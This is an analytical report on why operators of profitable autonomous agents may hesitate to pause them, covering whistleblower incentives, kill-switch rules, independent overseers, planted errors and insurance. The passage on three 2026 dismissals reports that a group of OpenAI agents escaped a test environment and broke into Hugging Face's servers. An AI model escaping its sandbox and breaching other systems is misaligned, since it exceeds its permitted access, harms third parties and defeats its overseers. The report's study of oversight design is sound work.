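If both firms paused, neither would take the other's trades. Suppose each thinks there is a 4.3 per cent chance that its agent is unsafe. An inspection is then worth about 30,000 dollars, before subtracting the cost of the pause. The table shows the firm's average gain or loss compared with both firms trading as usual.

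| | Competitor keeps trading | Competitor also pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps trading | 0 | +23,000 dollars |
| Firm pauses to inspect | −16,000 dollars | +7,000 dollars |

Both firms would be better off if they both paused than if neither did. But each does better by continuing to trade, whatever the other does, so neither will pause without some assurance that the other will too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives some support to Anthropic's argument that a slowdown has to cover the whole industry, because one company's promise to slow down doesn't stop the others from taking its customers.

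A company that would not pause anyway can use the same argument as an excuse. The argument also stops holding once the risk is high enough. At a 10 per cent chance that the agent is unsafe, an inspection would be worth about 70,000 dollars, and the trading firm should pause even if its competitor kept going. Competition can justify waiting for a stronger warning, but a company that would ignore every warning until its rivals stopped would have to believe that losing ground to them was worse than any harm its own system could cause.

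## Whether employees report problems when their pay depends on profits

The person who can stop an agent often relies on someone more junior to notice that something is wrong. At UBS, John Hughes knew about Adoboli's secret reserve months before the managers who could have closed the desk. In a company with many agents, the staff who read logs, check trades against a broker's records or answer complaints may have no power to pause anything and can only raise questions. If they keep quiet, an overseer who is willing to intervene may never learn of the problem.

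Suppose a clerk at the hypothetical trading firm finds a few orders on the broker's statement that are missing from the agent's log. Her bonus is 2 per cent of the agent's yearly profit, or about 24,000 dollars. If she reports the missing orders and the firm pauses the agent for a week, her bonus falls by 460 dollars. If the firm shuts the agent down with six months of the year left, she loses 12,000 dollars. Her colleagues lose money too and may blame her. If the owners decide she is a troublemaker, she could lose her job.

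The employee has much less to gain from reporting a problem. Her report might prevent a loss of 40 million dollars and save her job, but most of the benefit would go to the firm's owners, clients and lenders. She can also hope that someone else will report it. Her bonus gives her little reason to hide a problem that a short pause could fix, but more reason to hide one that might shut the agent down permanently. Fear of losing her job could matter more than the bonus in either case, and it would be just as strong at a firm whose agent earned nothing.

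### Stock options at companies accused of fraud

The best-known evidence that pay can keep employees quiet concerns stock options, which let an employee buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Options are worth more when the share price rises, so an employee who exposes false accounts may make her own options worthless. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, argue that companies use options to discourage whistleblowing, which means reporting wrongdoing to someone who can act on it.

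The study that Posner (2016) reports covered 663 American companies that shareholders sued over misleading accounts between 1996 and 2011, in 784 cases. It compared them with the other companies in a database of executive pay. The table shows the study's figures for average option grants to rank-and-file employees.

| Companies and period | Options granted, as a share of all the company's shares |
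|---|---|
| Accused companies before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies after it became public | 1.67% |
| Companies not accused | 1.62% |

Accused companies where no employee blew the whistle had granted options over 2.44 per cent of their shares during the alleged misreporting, compared with 1.37 per cent at those where an employee did. Employees' total holdings, including options from earlier years, showed a similar gap, at 6.14 and 3.47 per cent.

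Both results are what one would expect if options discouraged employees from speaking up. But Call and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial, because they could not observe why any employee spoke up or kept quiet. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, makes the same objection, calls the results puzzling in several respects, and asks for research that could rule out other explanations.

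The averages give some reason for doubt, because the accused companies were already granting more options than other companies before the alleged misreporting began. That earlier gap was nearly two-thirds as large as the gap during the alleged misreporting. The accused companies may have been the kind that pays in options anyway, such as fast-growing technology businesses, and such companies may also be more tempted to exaggerate their profits. The later fall in grants could also have an innocent explanation, since American accounting rules made companies count options as an expense from about 2006, and many companies cut back.

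Company size could help explain the gap in whistleblowing, because a large company has more employees who might report a fraud and usually grants options over a smaller percentage of its shares. The comparison also depends on a fairly small group, since only about 10 per cent of the accused companies had a whistleblower, according to *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They're Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017). Morris also notes that every company in the sample got caught. If options kept employees quiet so effectively that some frauds never came to light, the study would have missed the cases where options had the most effect.

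*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that when companies gave more options to ordinary staff, they also managed their earnings more, by changing real business decisions instead of accounting estimates. A shortage of cash might lead a company to do both, but neither that nor an overvalued share price explained the link, which was weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely. This makes it more plausible that options affect how employees behave, although managing earnings is often legal and the study did not measure whether employees kept quiet about problems.

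CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) suggests that outside monitors watch a company's financial reporting more closely when its ordinary employees receive large option grants. If so, they may expose some frauds before an employee reports them, and whistleblowing would be rarer at such companies even if no employee had kept quiet for money.

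It is also unclear why an executive hiding a fraud would give stock options to the whole workforce, because most employees would know nothing about the fraud and paying off the few who did would cost less.

Rajgopal has offered a simpler explanation for silence at the bank Wells Fargo. In Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), he says that nobody there spoke up about the misconduct of 5,300 employees for fear of losing their jobs. But some Wells Fargo employees told CNN that year that the bank had fired them after they called its ethics line.

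The study is suggestive evidence that a stake in a company's success discourages employees from reporting problems. A clerk whose bonus depends on an autonomous agent is in a similar position. The comparison fits best for future income, because even an option that an employee has held for years depends on the future share price. The study therefore does not show whether money already received would discourage reports.

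### Experiments on stock pay

Experiments can vary employees' pay while keeping the fraud the same. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a draft paper by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, reports an experiment with 211 people who had received stock options, most of them managers or executives. Participants read about a department manager who finds that a superior is overstating profits by recording expenses as assets. Options made up about 80 per cent of the department manager's pay. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline.

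The shares were trading at 30 dollars. Half of the participants had options to buy at 20 dollars, which were valuable, and the other half had options to buy at 40 dollars, which were worthless unless the shares rose above that price. Participants could use the first quarter of their options either the next day or four years later.

People with valuable options that they could use the next day were the most willing to report, with an average rating of 6.04. They should have been the least willing if options discouraged reporting. People with worthless options available the next day averaged 5.45. When the options were four years away, people with valuable options were less willing to report (5.49) than people with worthless ones (5.80).

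Scheetz and colleagues suggest that people with something valuable to lose want to stop the damage quickly. Another possible explanation is that they planned to sell their stock before reporting. Of the participants whose options were about to become usable, 65 per cent said they would sell on discovering the fraud, and most participants knew that this was insider trading. But those who planned to sell were no more likely to say they would report, which counts against this explanation. The differences between the four groups were small, and some were significant only by a lenient statistical test.

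A comparison group of 216 people, whose scenario involved no options, gave an average rating of 5.85, against 5.69 for the whole options group. The difference was not statistically significant, which Scheetz and colleagues take as support for Sloan. The support is weak, because they recruited the comparison group separately and 57 per cent of its members had held options themselves. The high ratings may also overstate how often people report real frauds. Nearly everyone expected to report the fraud to a hotline in an imaginary case, whereas very few of the companies in the study by Call and colleagues had a whistleblower.

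Restrictions on selling shares have mixed effects as well. An employee who can sell freely might do so before a scandal breaks, while one with restricted stock can't sell for a set period and is exposed to any fall in the share price during that time. *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018), an experiment with managers, found that restricted stock could make reporting more likely than unrestricted stock did if there was also a large reward for reporting. Without a large reward, restricted stock could make whistleblowing systems less effective.

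*Restricted Stock Is on the Rise* (2022) found that people in public companies were more inclined to report problems when they had to wait longer for their restricted stock, while those in private companies were more inclined to do so when the wait was shorter. Private companies' shares are usually hard to sell, so their employees may see a long wait differently.

These experiments make it doubtful that owning a stake in a company always affects reporting in the same way. The trading firm's clerk has a simpler incentive than most of the participants, because her annual bonus falls when the agent stops and she has no shares to protect from a later scandal. The prediction that profit-sharing discourages reports may therefore hold better for her than for a long-term shareholder.

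### Paying people to report

If money can keep people quiet, paying them to report problems should encourage them to speak up. Researchers have tested the effect of such rewards more thoroughly, partly because American law offers them. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the government and keep up to 30 per cent of the money recovered.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators exposed many of them, while investors, auditors and the SEC exposed fewer than half. Employees exposed 14 per cent of the frauds in industries where the False Claims Act did not apply and 41 per cent where it did.

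That difference may not come entirely from the rewards. The act mostly matters in industries that sell to the government, such as healthcare, where employees may find fraud easier to recognise or more offensive. Court decisions provide a better test, because they changed the rewards in some parts of the country but not others. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined more than 5,000 lawsuits under the act and three appeals-court rulings that made suing more lucrative. Courts bound by those rulings then received 6.9 per cent more lawsuits.

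Dey and colleagues found no evidence for critics' fears that rewards encourage baseless claims or lead employees to bypass their managers. The government investigated the new cases for longer, a larger share ended in a settlement, and employees were as likely as before to raise the problem inside the company first. When they did, companies ignored most of the allegations and opened an internal investigation into only 6 per cent, according to the whistleblowers' accounts.

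The lawsuits also show what employees risk. Whistleblowers reported being fired in more than a third of cases and facing no retaliation in only 21 per cent. Dey and colleagues used the neighbourhoods where people lived to estimate roughly that whistleblowers' incomes were later about 7 to 9 per cent lower than those of similar colleagues, a loss of up to 6,500 dollars a year. They put the average expected reward at about 140,000 dollars, which would cover such a loss for more than 20 years. But this average includes cases that paid nothing, and the data leave out employees who were too frightened to sue.

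*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment showing that the effect of a reward for reporting depends on who is watching. Students were grouped into firms, each with a manager and two employees. The manager could break the law to double a fund that all three shared. Doing so cost each of six members of the public $1. Reporting the manager cost an employee $2.50 but, in half of the sessions, also earned a $5 reward.

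| What the public knew and could do | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know of the harm, could not comment | 19% | 59% |
| Did not know of the harm, could send approval or disapproval | 9% | 40% |
| Knew of the harm, could not comment | 23% | 21% |
| Knew of the harm, could send approval or disapproval | 18% | 57% |

The reward had a large effect in three of the four situations and none in the fourth. Butler and colleagues can only guess why the fourth differed. People who already felt a duty to protect the public may have found that taking money spoiled the act, unless they could also expect approval.

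The employees in this experiment each profited by up to 3 dollars from the manager's crime, and kept the money even if they reported the crime. That money is closer to a sunk gain than stock options are. But every employee stood to profit, so the experiment cannot show whether profiting made them less willing to report. They also had to decide what they would do if the manager broke the law before they had received any money.

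Rewards for reporting problems may backfire if they are too small or too large. In an experiment described by NC State (2015), people who had been offered money to report a fraud became more likely to report it when the sum went up. Taylor, one of the researchers, thinks the first offer made them see reporting as a financial decision, so a reward that seems too small could put people off. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which very large rewards lead managers to tell their staff less about problems, which leaves fewer people able to fix or report them.

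The clerk at the trading firm would probably receive no reward. Under the SEC's programme, a whistleblower can collect 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in a successful case, but only if someone has broken securities law, and the few orders missing from the clerk's log might be a software error. Rewards are therefore most useful when an employee already has good evidence of a crime. They do little to encourage employees to raise early, uncertain concerns, which could lead an overseer to pause an agent before it does any harm.

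### OpenAI's exit agreements

Many employees of AI companies own equity worth far more than their salaries. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused, or who later broke the promise, could lose vested equity, which they had already fully earned. At the time, this equity consisted mainly of units that entitled holders to a share of the company's future profits.

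Employers normally cannot take back vested equity. Under the agreements, former employees could still lose it by speaking out, a threat that discourages criticism much more directly than granting options and hoping that staff protect the share price.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promise not to criticise the company.

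In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate other OpenAI agreements, which they said made staff give up their right to rewards for reporting to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such reports. The SEC penalised D. E. Shaw and Two Sigma for clauses about complaints to regulators, not rewards.

OpenAI's agreements gave people a financial reason to keep quiet, but they do not show how many kept quiet for that reason. Some who signed may have had nothing to report, and others may have stayed silent out of loyalty or to protect their careers. Kokotajlo's refusal shows that even a very large sum does not silence everyone, but people who took the money and kept quiet would be much harder to find.

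### Three dismissals in October 2026

Current employees can lose their jobs as well as their equity. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (Kelvin Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026).

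The researchers dispute this. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate after a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping advanced AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

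The published accounts do not establish who is right. OpenAI has not described the violations in detail, perhaps because doing so would reveal more sensitive information, and the researchers have an interest in defending their conduct. The letter also raises the concern that the company's messages about the dismissals have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, since employees who can't tell which conversations broke the rules may avoid all of them.

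Neither side's account links the dismissals to equity or bonuses, so the case is not evidence that a share in the profits keeps employees quiet. None of the studies of stock pay focused on AI companies. The claim that equity silences their staff is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with accounting fraud and on the wording of the exit agreements.

### Legal protection for AI whistleblowers

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken a particular law, so they may not protect an employee who reports that an AI system is dangerous but legal. California tried to fill part of this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious public danger, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also give these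 employees an anonymous way to report problems inside the company.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who found a problem might not qualify. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Protected reports can go to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to respond. The law does not name outside evaluators such as METR, so employees who share concerns with one may have to rely on other laws for protection.

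The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect more people. It would forbid employers to retaliate against staff who report security flaws in AI systems or substantial dangers to public safety, health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double the pay they lost, and employees could not waive these rights in an employment contract.

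Neither measure offers a reward, so an employee who reports a danger would at best end up about where she started, apart from any damages. The measures also wouldn't make up for a smaller bonus if the company listened to her and paused a profitable system. California's law wouldn't help the trading firm's clerk, because her employer does not develop advanced models and even a loss of 40 million dollars is far below the law's threshold.

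## Rules and pay arrangements meant to keep operators willing to intervene

Protecting employees who report a problem helps only if someone acts on the report. Regulators and firms have several ways to make action more likely, most of which predate AI agents. These address different causes of inaction, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | Cause it leaves in place |
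|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | Reluctance to give up income when a warning appears | Pressure to raise the limit |
| Independent overseers | Bias from a share in the profits | Fading attention |
| Deferred pay and clawback | Bonuses that ignore later losses | Losses far larger than anyone's bonus |
| Bonuses for accurate oversight | The effort of checking | Faults that nobody can yet identify |
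| Rotation and planted errors | Fading attention | The cost of pausing |
| Liability and insurance | Losses that fall on other people | Employees' own incentives |

### Limits that stop an agent automatically

A limit set in advance works even if the overseer is reluctant to intervene, because the agent stops automatically. Virtu chose to lock its strategies in this way, and European law requires something similar. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, which the regulation calls kill functionality. Cancelling orders leaves the firm's existing positions open, so the firm must also plan how to manage them and how to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. It must test those plans every year.

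These duties make a firm able to stop an algorithm, but they don't specify when it must. A firm could comply while its overseer delayed stopping the algorithm to earn another week's income. Other parts of the regulation depend less on the overseer. Firms must count how often an algorithm repeats a strategy and disable the system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee turns it back on. They must also block orders that threaten their own risk limits, and orders from traders who lack permission to trade an instrument.

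If the hypothetical trading firm had applied that last rule by limiting its agent to a list of permitted markets, the agent would have needed the overseer's approval to buy a commodity it had never traded. The overseer would have made that decision before the trading began, instead of having to decide whether to stop it once it was under way.

In the United States, the market access rule requires brokers to keep their risk controls under their own direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, and to restrict their trading systems to authorised people, according to the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The SEC also requires brokers to ensure that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. A trading firm that reaches the market through a broker therefore can't lift the broker's limit itself, even if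 its agent is making money.

Neither rule guarantees that the controls will work. The American rule was already in force when Knight Capital's router failed in 2012, and the SEC found that Knight had broken it.

### Who can raise a limit

An automatic limit moves the difficult decision to whoever can change the limit. The EU regulation allows a firm to release a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorise it.

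The firm's overall limits are easier to raise because the firm sets them itself. It must base them on factors that include its capital, its tolerance for risk and how long it has traded by algorithm. A profitable year adds to its capital and experience, so the firm can justify higher limits under the regulation. Sometimes this is reasonable, since a firm with more capital can survive a larger loss.

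Profits also give an operator bad reasons to raise an agent's limit. Staff can calculate what the agent would have earned on the trades a limit blocked, but they usually can't identify the disaster it prevented. The agent's record can also mislead them. Fourteen good months with positions of up to 5 million dollars are weak evidence about positions of 20 million, which may be too large to sell quickly in a falling market. A broker may be just as willing to raise a limit, because it earns more fees when its client trades more.

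FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes some firms that set limits at unreasonable levels for their business. Others lacked adequate procedures for changing limits during the day, such as requiring approval, recording a reason or making sure temporary increases ended. FINRA does not count these cases or explain why the firms changed their limits, so its findings cannot show whether profitable desks obtained increases more easily.

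After a sudden market crash in the Nordic countries in 2022, ESMA (the EU's markets regulator) and national authorities examined how firms check orders before sending them, and found similar weaknesses. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), most firms had such controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. The non-binding briefing treats a change to a risk threshold or to a kill switch's logic as a material change, which the firm must approve and record, and should consider testing. Firms that use another company's algorithm should also be able to suspend it without that company's consent.

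A firm could further protect its limits by making every increase expire automatically and by requiring approvers to decide without seeing the agent's recent profits. No published trial shows whether this would work. ESMA and FINRA reviewed whether firms had adequate controls, but not whether those controls had reduced losses or made anyone more willing to stop a profitable algorithm.

### Overseers outside the business

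An overseer who does not share in the profits has less reason to hope that a doubtful trade is sound. The EU regulation requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function to monitor its trading in real time. The risk function does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. An outside company can fill this role, which would suit a small firm. The requirement covers the risk staff's reporting lines but not their pay.

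The best-known evidence on independent risk functions comes from American banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored large banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was closer to the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less tail risk during it. Between 1995 and 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have less tail risk the next year.

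It is hard to tell whether the risk managers caused this. A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, even if the officer had little effect on the lending. Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which controls for permanent differences between banks. But a bank can become more cautious in the same year that it strengthens its risk function. The true effect could also be larger than it looks, because a bank that plans to take more risk may hire stronger risk managers first.

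The Gujarat experiment with centrally paid auditors is better evidence of cause and effect, but it combined independence with surprise checks on the auditors' work. The checks may matter too, since independent staff can also let warnings pass, as Société Générale's control staff did.

### Pay that an overseer can still lose

An annual bonus may reward an overseer for profits that come before a disaster. Under deferral, the firm pays the bonus years later and can cancel it if the profits prove illusory. Under clawback, the firm can recover a bonus it has already paid. In both cases, what happens to the agent later can still change how much the overseer keeps.

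EU and British rules make large banks defer, for at least four years, part of the bonuses of staff who take significant risks. American clawback rules are narrower. Since 2023, they have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on misstated accounts. A company that accurately reported a rare, large loss would have no accounts to correct, so its executives would not have to repay anything under those rules.

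Deferred pay may be too small to change an overseer's decision. Suppose the trading firm's overseer earns 2 per cent of the agent's profit, or 2,000 dollars a month. The firm holds back all of it for four years and cancels it if there is a tail loss, so by the end of the four years she has 96,000 dollars at stake. An agent she knows is unsafe has a 2 per cent chance of a tail loss each month, so letting it run costs her an average of 1,920 dollars a month, slightly less than the 2,000 she earns from it. If she considered only her bonus, she would leave the agent on.

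The operator would need 800,000 dollars at stake, or 2 per cent of the 40 million dollar loss, to have the same reason to stop the agent as an owner who bore the whole loss. Her salary and reputation would make up some of the difference. Deferring her pay has the least effect in the first months, when she has little to lose. The effect grows as her deferred pay builds up, which is useful because her attention may be fading by then.

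Delaying pay can by itself do harm. In part of an experiment with Indian loan officers, Cole, Kanz and Klapper paid rewards three months late, which weakened their effect, including the incentive to examine applications carefully. Deferral is therefore a poor substitute for pay that depends on good oversight. There is no direct evidence on how it affects people who can stop an autonomous agent.

### Paying for accurate oversight

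A firm could instead pay the overseer for judging the agent correctly. *Human-AI Complementarity* reports that Google DeepMind tested this kind of bonus with people who checked whether AI-written sentences were true. Participants who were at least 80 per cent accurate earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay. The main comparison used sentences on which an AI fact-checker had low confidence in its verdict.

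The bonus did not improve overall accuracy. People working without the fact-checker were right 67.3 per cent of the time with no bonus and 68.9 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences that the fact-checker had got wrong, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent, which was only just statistically significant. These participants never saw the fact-checker's verdicts, so their improvement on these hard sentences does not show that they became more willing to overrule an AI system.

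Other participants saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict. When the verdict was wrong, they did worse than people working alone, and the bonus did not fix this. Earlier research had found that larger rewards reduced over-reliance. The 80 per cent target may have seemed out of reach on such difficult material. The researchers also tested the bonus with assisted participants a week after they tested the comparison group.

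Changing what people saw was more effective. When the fact-checker showed only its search results and quotations, accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent without a bonus, and on the sentences the fact-checker had got wrong, people did no worse than those working alone. An overseer could likewise look at the market data before reading the agent's explanation of a trade. The benefit may not last. In a later round, when unassisted participants had become more accurate, the evidence alone no longer helped, and showing the full verdict with a confidence score reduced accuracy from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent.

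Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that ordinary rewards for accuracy encourage people to rely on AI too much, because they do not cover the effort of thinking. In their model, a rational person accepts an AI system's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Here P(AI) and P(H) are the chances that the AI system and the person are right, λ is the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If a correct answer earns the person 6 pence, a wrong one carries no penalty and she values avoiding the effort of thinking at a penny, she will accept answers from a system up to 17 percentage points less accurate than she is.

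A bonus for answering correctly without the AI system can cancel this effect. It has to equal the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, because they receive it only when they are right. In a test of this idea, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, and for each one they could accept an AI system's answer or choose their own. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had answered independently. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had answered independently and the AI system had low confidence on that image.

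| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI system's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images that people judge better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to answer alone but gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI system, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the differences in overall accuracy as statistically significant, but each was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and groups of 60 people would normally be far too small to detect a difference of that size. The 7.4-point gain on images that people judge better than the AI does is more promising, though still modest compared with the variation between individuals.

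Some participants admitted choosing to answer alone and then copying the AI system's answer to collect the bonus. The last row of the table overstates this behaviour, because someone who works out the right answer themselves will often agree with the AI. Still, an employer who paid an overseer for every question she asked would probably get many pointless questions.

Paying operators extra when the AI system is unsure avoids some of that waste, but an agent may be fully confident in a strategy with a hidden tail risk. Bonuses for accuracy also require someone to know the right answer. An employer can check the label an image classifier assigns, but a trading firm may not learn for years whether leaving its agent alone was a mistake.

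### Rotation and planted errors

Planted errors let an employer test operators on cases with known answers. They may also keep operators alert, because people often miss things they rarely see. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. In later experiments with simulated baggage X-rays, people were better at finding rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback.

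*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for people who approve agents' actions at financial firms. The firm would occasionally insert a harmless but clearly incorrect proposal, intercept it before it took effect and record whether the reviewer caught it. The firm would also track how long reviewers took over each approval and how often they edited or rejected the agent's proposals.

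The results would affect how the firm classified the agent. Hsu and colleagues divide agents into five tiers of autonomy. In the middle tier, a person approves every important action. In the next tier up, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it needs it. If the records showed that reviewers approved by reflex, the firm would have to place the agent in the higher tier, even if its software still required a click. The firm could no longer count those clicks as a safeguard. The proposal is a draft from September 2026 and reports no trial of the test.

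Rejection rates can fall because agents improve or because people stop checking their work, as the study of code reviewers showed. Planting errors can help show which has happened, but only if there are enough of them. An overseer who caught 14 out of 20 planted errors in a year might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 46 to 88 per cent. Detecting a fall from 80 to 60 per cent would take roughly 80 planted errors in each period, so a small firm would have to combine results from several years, and the overseer might miss a real fault in that time.

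The test is also a better measure of reviewers' attention than of their willingness to intervene. A reviewer loses nothing by rejecting a fake proposal, but pausing the trading agent costs the firm 23,000 dollars. To learn whether its overseer would accept that cost, the firm would have to plant a warning in the log, let her order a pause, and only then tell her it was a drill.

Rotating overseers replaces someone who has grown used to an agent with someone who has not. It can also change what the outgoing overseer reports. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Andrew Hertzberg, José María Liberti and Daniel Paravisini, 2010) studied a bank in Argentina that reassigned its loan officers every three years, and found that officers rated their borrowers more accurately when a reassignment was approaching. The officers seem to have disclosed bad news because a successor would otherwise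 find it. An overseer who had explained away several odd log entries might report them for the same reason.

This is good evidence that rotation exposes problems, although the officers were assessing borrowers, not deciding whether to stop a machine. The successor also has to understand the job, which Kerviel's inexperienced second manager did not.

### Should a good record earn an agent more freedom?

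Many AI developers and safety researchers favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs approval for fewer actions as it proves reliable. Nobody can review every step of a long task, and someone who has to approve hundreds of harmless actions may also approve a dangerous one. On this view, requiring fewer approvals lets people concentrate on the decisions where their judgement matters.

Research on habituation suggests that a long run of good results leads people to stop checking. Hsu and colleagues warn that someone supervising a competent system tends to become slow and disengaged. They suggest requiring supervisors to engage when particular hazards arise, however well the agent has performed.

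The two sides agree that constant approval eventually stops working, but they disagree about whether a good record is a reason to inspect less. The answer depends on what kind of failure the operator fears. If a person has carefully checked 1,000 customer refunds handled by an agent and found no mistakes, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the agent gets fewer than about 3 in 1,000 wrong. Relaxing approval is sensible here because the error rate is low and the operator can reverse a wrong refund later.

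The trading firm can learn much less from its agent's record. If every month carried a 2 per cent chance of a tail loss, the firm would need about 149 months without one, or more than twelve years, to rule out that level of risk with the same confidence. It also couldn't reverse the loss. A few good years should not persuade it to stop looking for a hidden risk.

Even a long record of small, reversible tasks is weak evidence of an agent's reliability if nobody checked the work properly. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes a year, and its overseer catches eight in the first year and four in the second. The agent appears to have become twice as reliable, although only her attention has changed. If the firm responds by reducing inspection again, she will find even fewer mistakes, and the record will look better every year. The firm can prevent this by planting errors and counting how many she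 misses.

An agent's record also goes out of date when the agent changes. Under the proposal by Hsu and colleagues, evidence of an agent's reliability would expire after a set period, or sooner if the firm gave the agent riskier powers, removed an important control or changed its model in a way that could affect its behaviour. For example, an agent that had gained autonomy through its record of trading futures would have to qualify again before trading options.

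The two positions are easier to reconcile if approval and inspection are separate decisions. An operator can stop approving each action but still inspect a random sample, at a rate set before the agent makes a profit. If 2 per cent of an agent's trades contained a visible fault, checking 50 random trades a month would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty trade within three months. Random checks would miss dangers that aren't visible in any single trade, so the firm would also need to keep testing the agent in simulated market crashes, even after a profitable year.

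### Article 14, liability and insurance

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, does not yet apply, so there is no evidence of how it affects operators' behaviour. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

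The EU AI Act's human oversight requirement will mainly help people who are unable to intervene or who trust a system too readily, not those with a financial reason to hold back. A trading agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses in finance includes checking creditworthiness but not trading.

Liability changes an operator's financial incentives directly, by making it pay for harm to others. Its effect depends on how much the operator owns. If a tail loss cost 40 million dollars, a court could order the trading firm to pay all of it, but the firm would go bankrupt and its owners would lose only the 10 million they have in the business. A large company can't limit its losses this way, but the penalty may still be smaller than the gain, as Meta expected with its scam advertisements.

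Liability also depends on the kind of harm. The EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They entitle individuals to compensation for injury and for damage to property or data, so they would not cover a client's trading losses.

Compulsory insurance could give a firm a reason to intervene even if it is too small to pay for the harm its agent might cause. After fourteen clean months, a fair premium to cover the 30 million dollars in losses that others would bear is about 95,000 dollars a month. The unexplained log entry would raise the premium to about 217,000 dollars, more than twice what the agent earns in a month, so the owners would have a strong reason to stop the agent.

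That works only if the insurer learns about the log entry and can raise the price. If the firm had paid a fixed premium in January, the entry would not raise its costs for the rest of the year, and the owners would be no more willing to intervene than before. They might also hide the entry to keep the next premium low. If the policy also covered their own 10 million dollars, they would have even less reason to stop the agent.

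An insurer could read the agent's logs itself, or refuse to pay if the firm had ignored a warning. It would then act as an independent overseer that would lose money if the agent failed but had no share in the agent's profits. But insurers have little experience pricing the risk of agent failures, and no study has yet tested whether insured operators stop their agents sooner.
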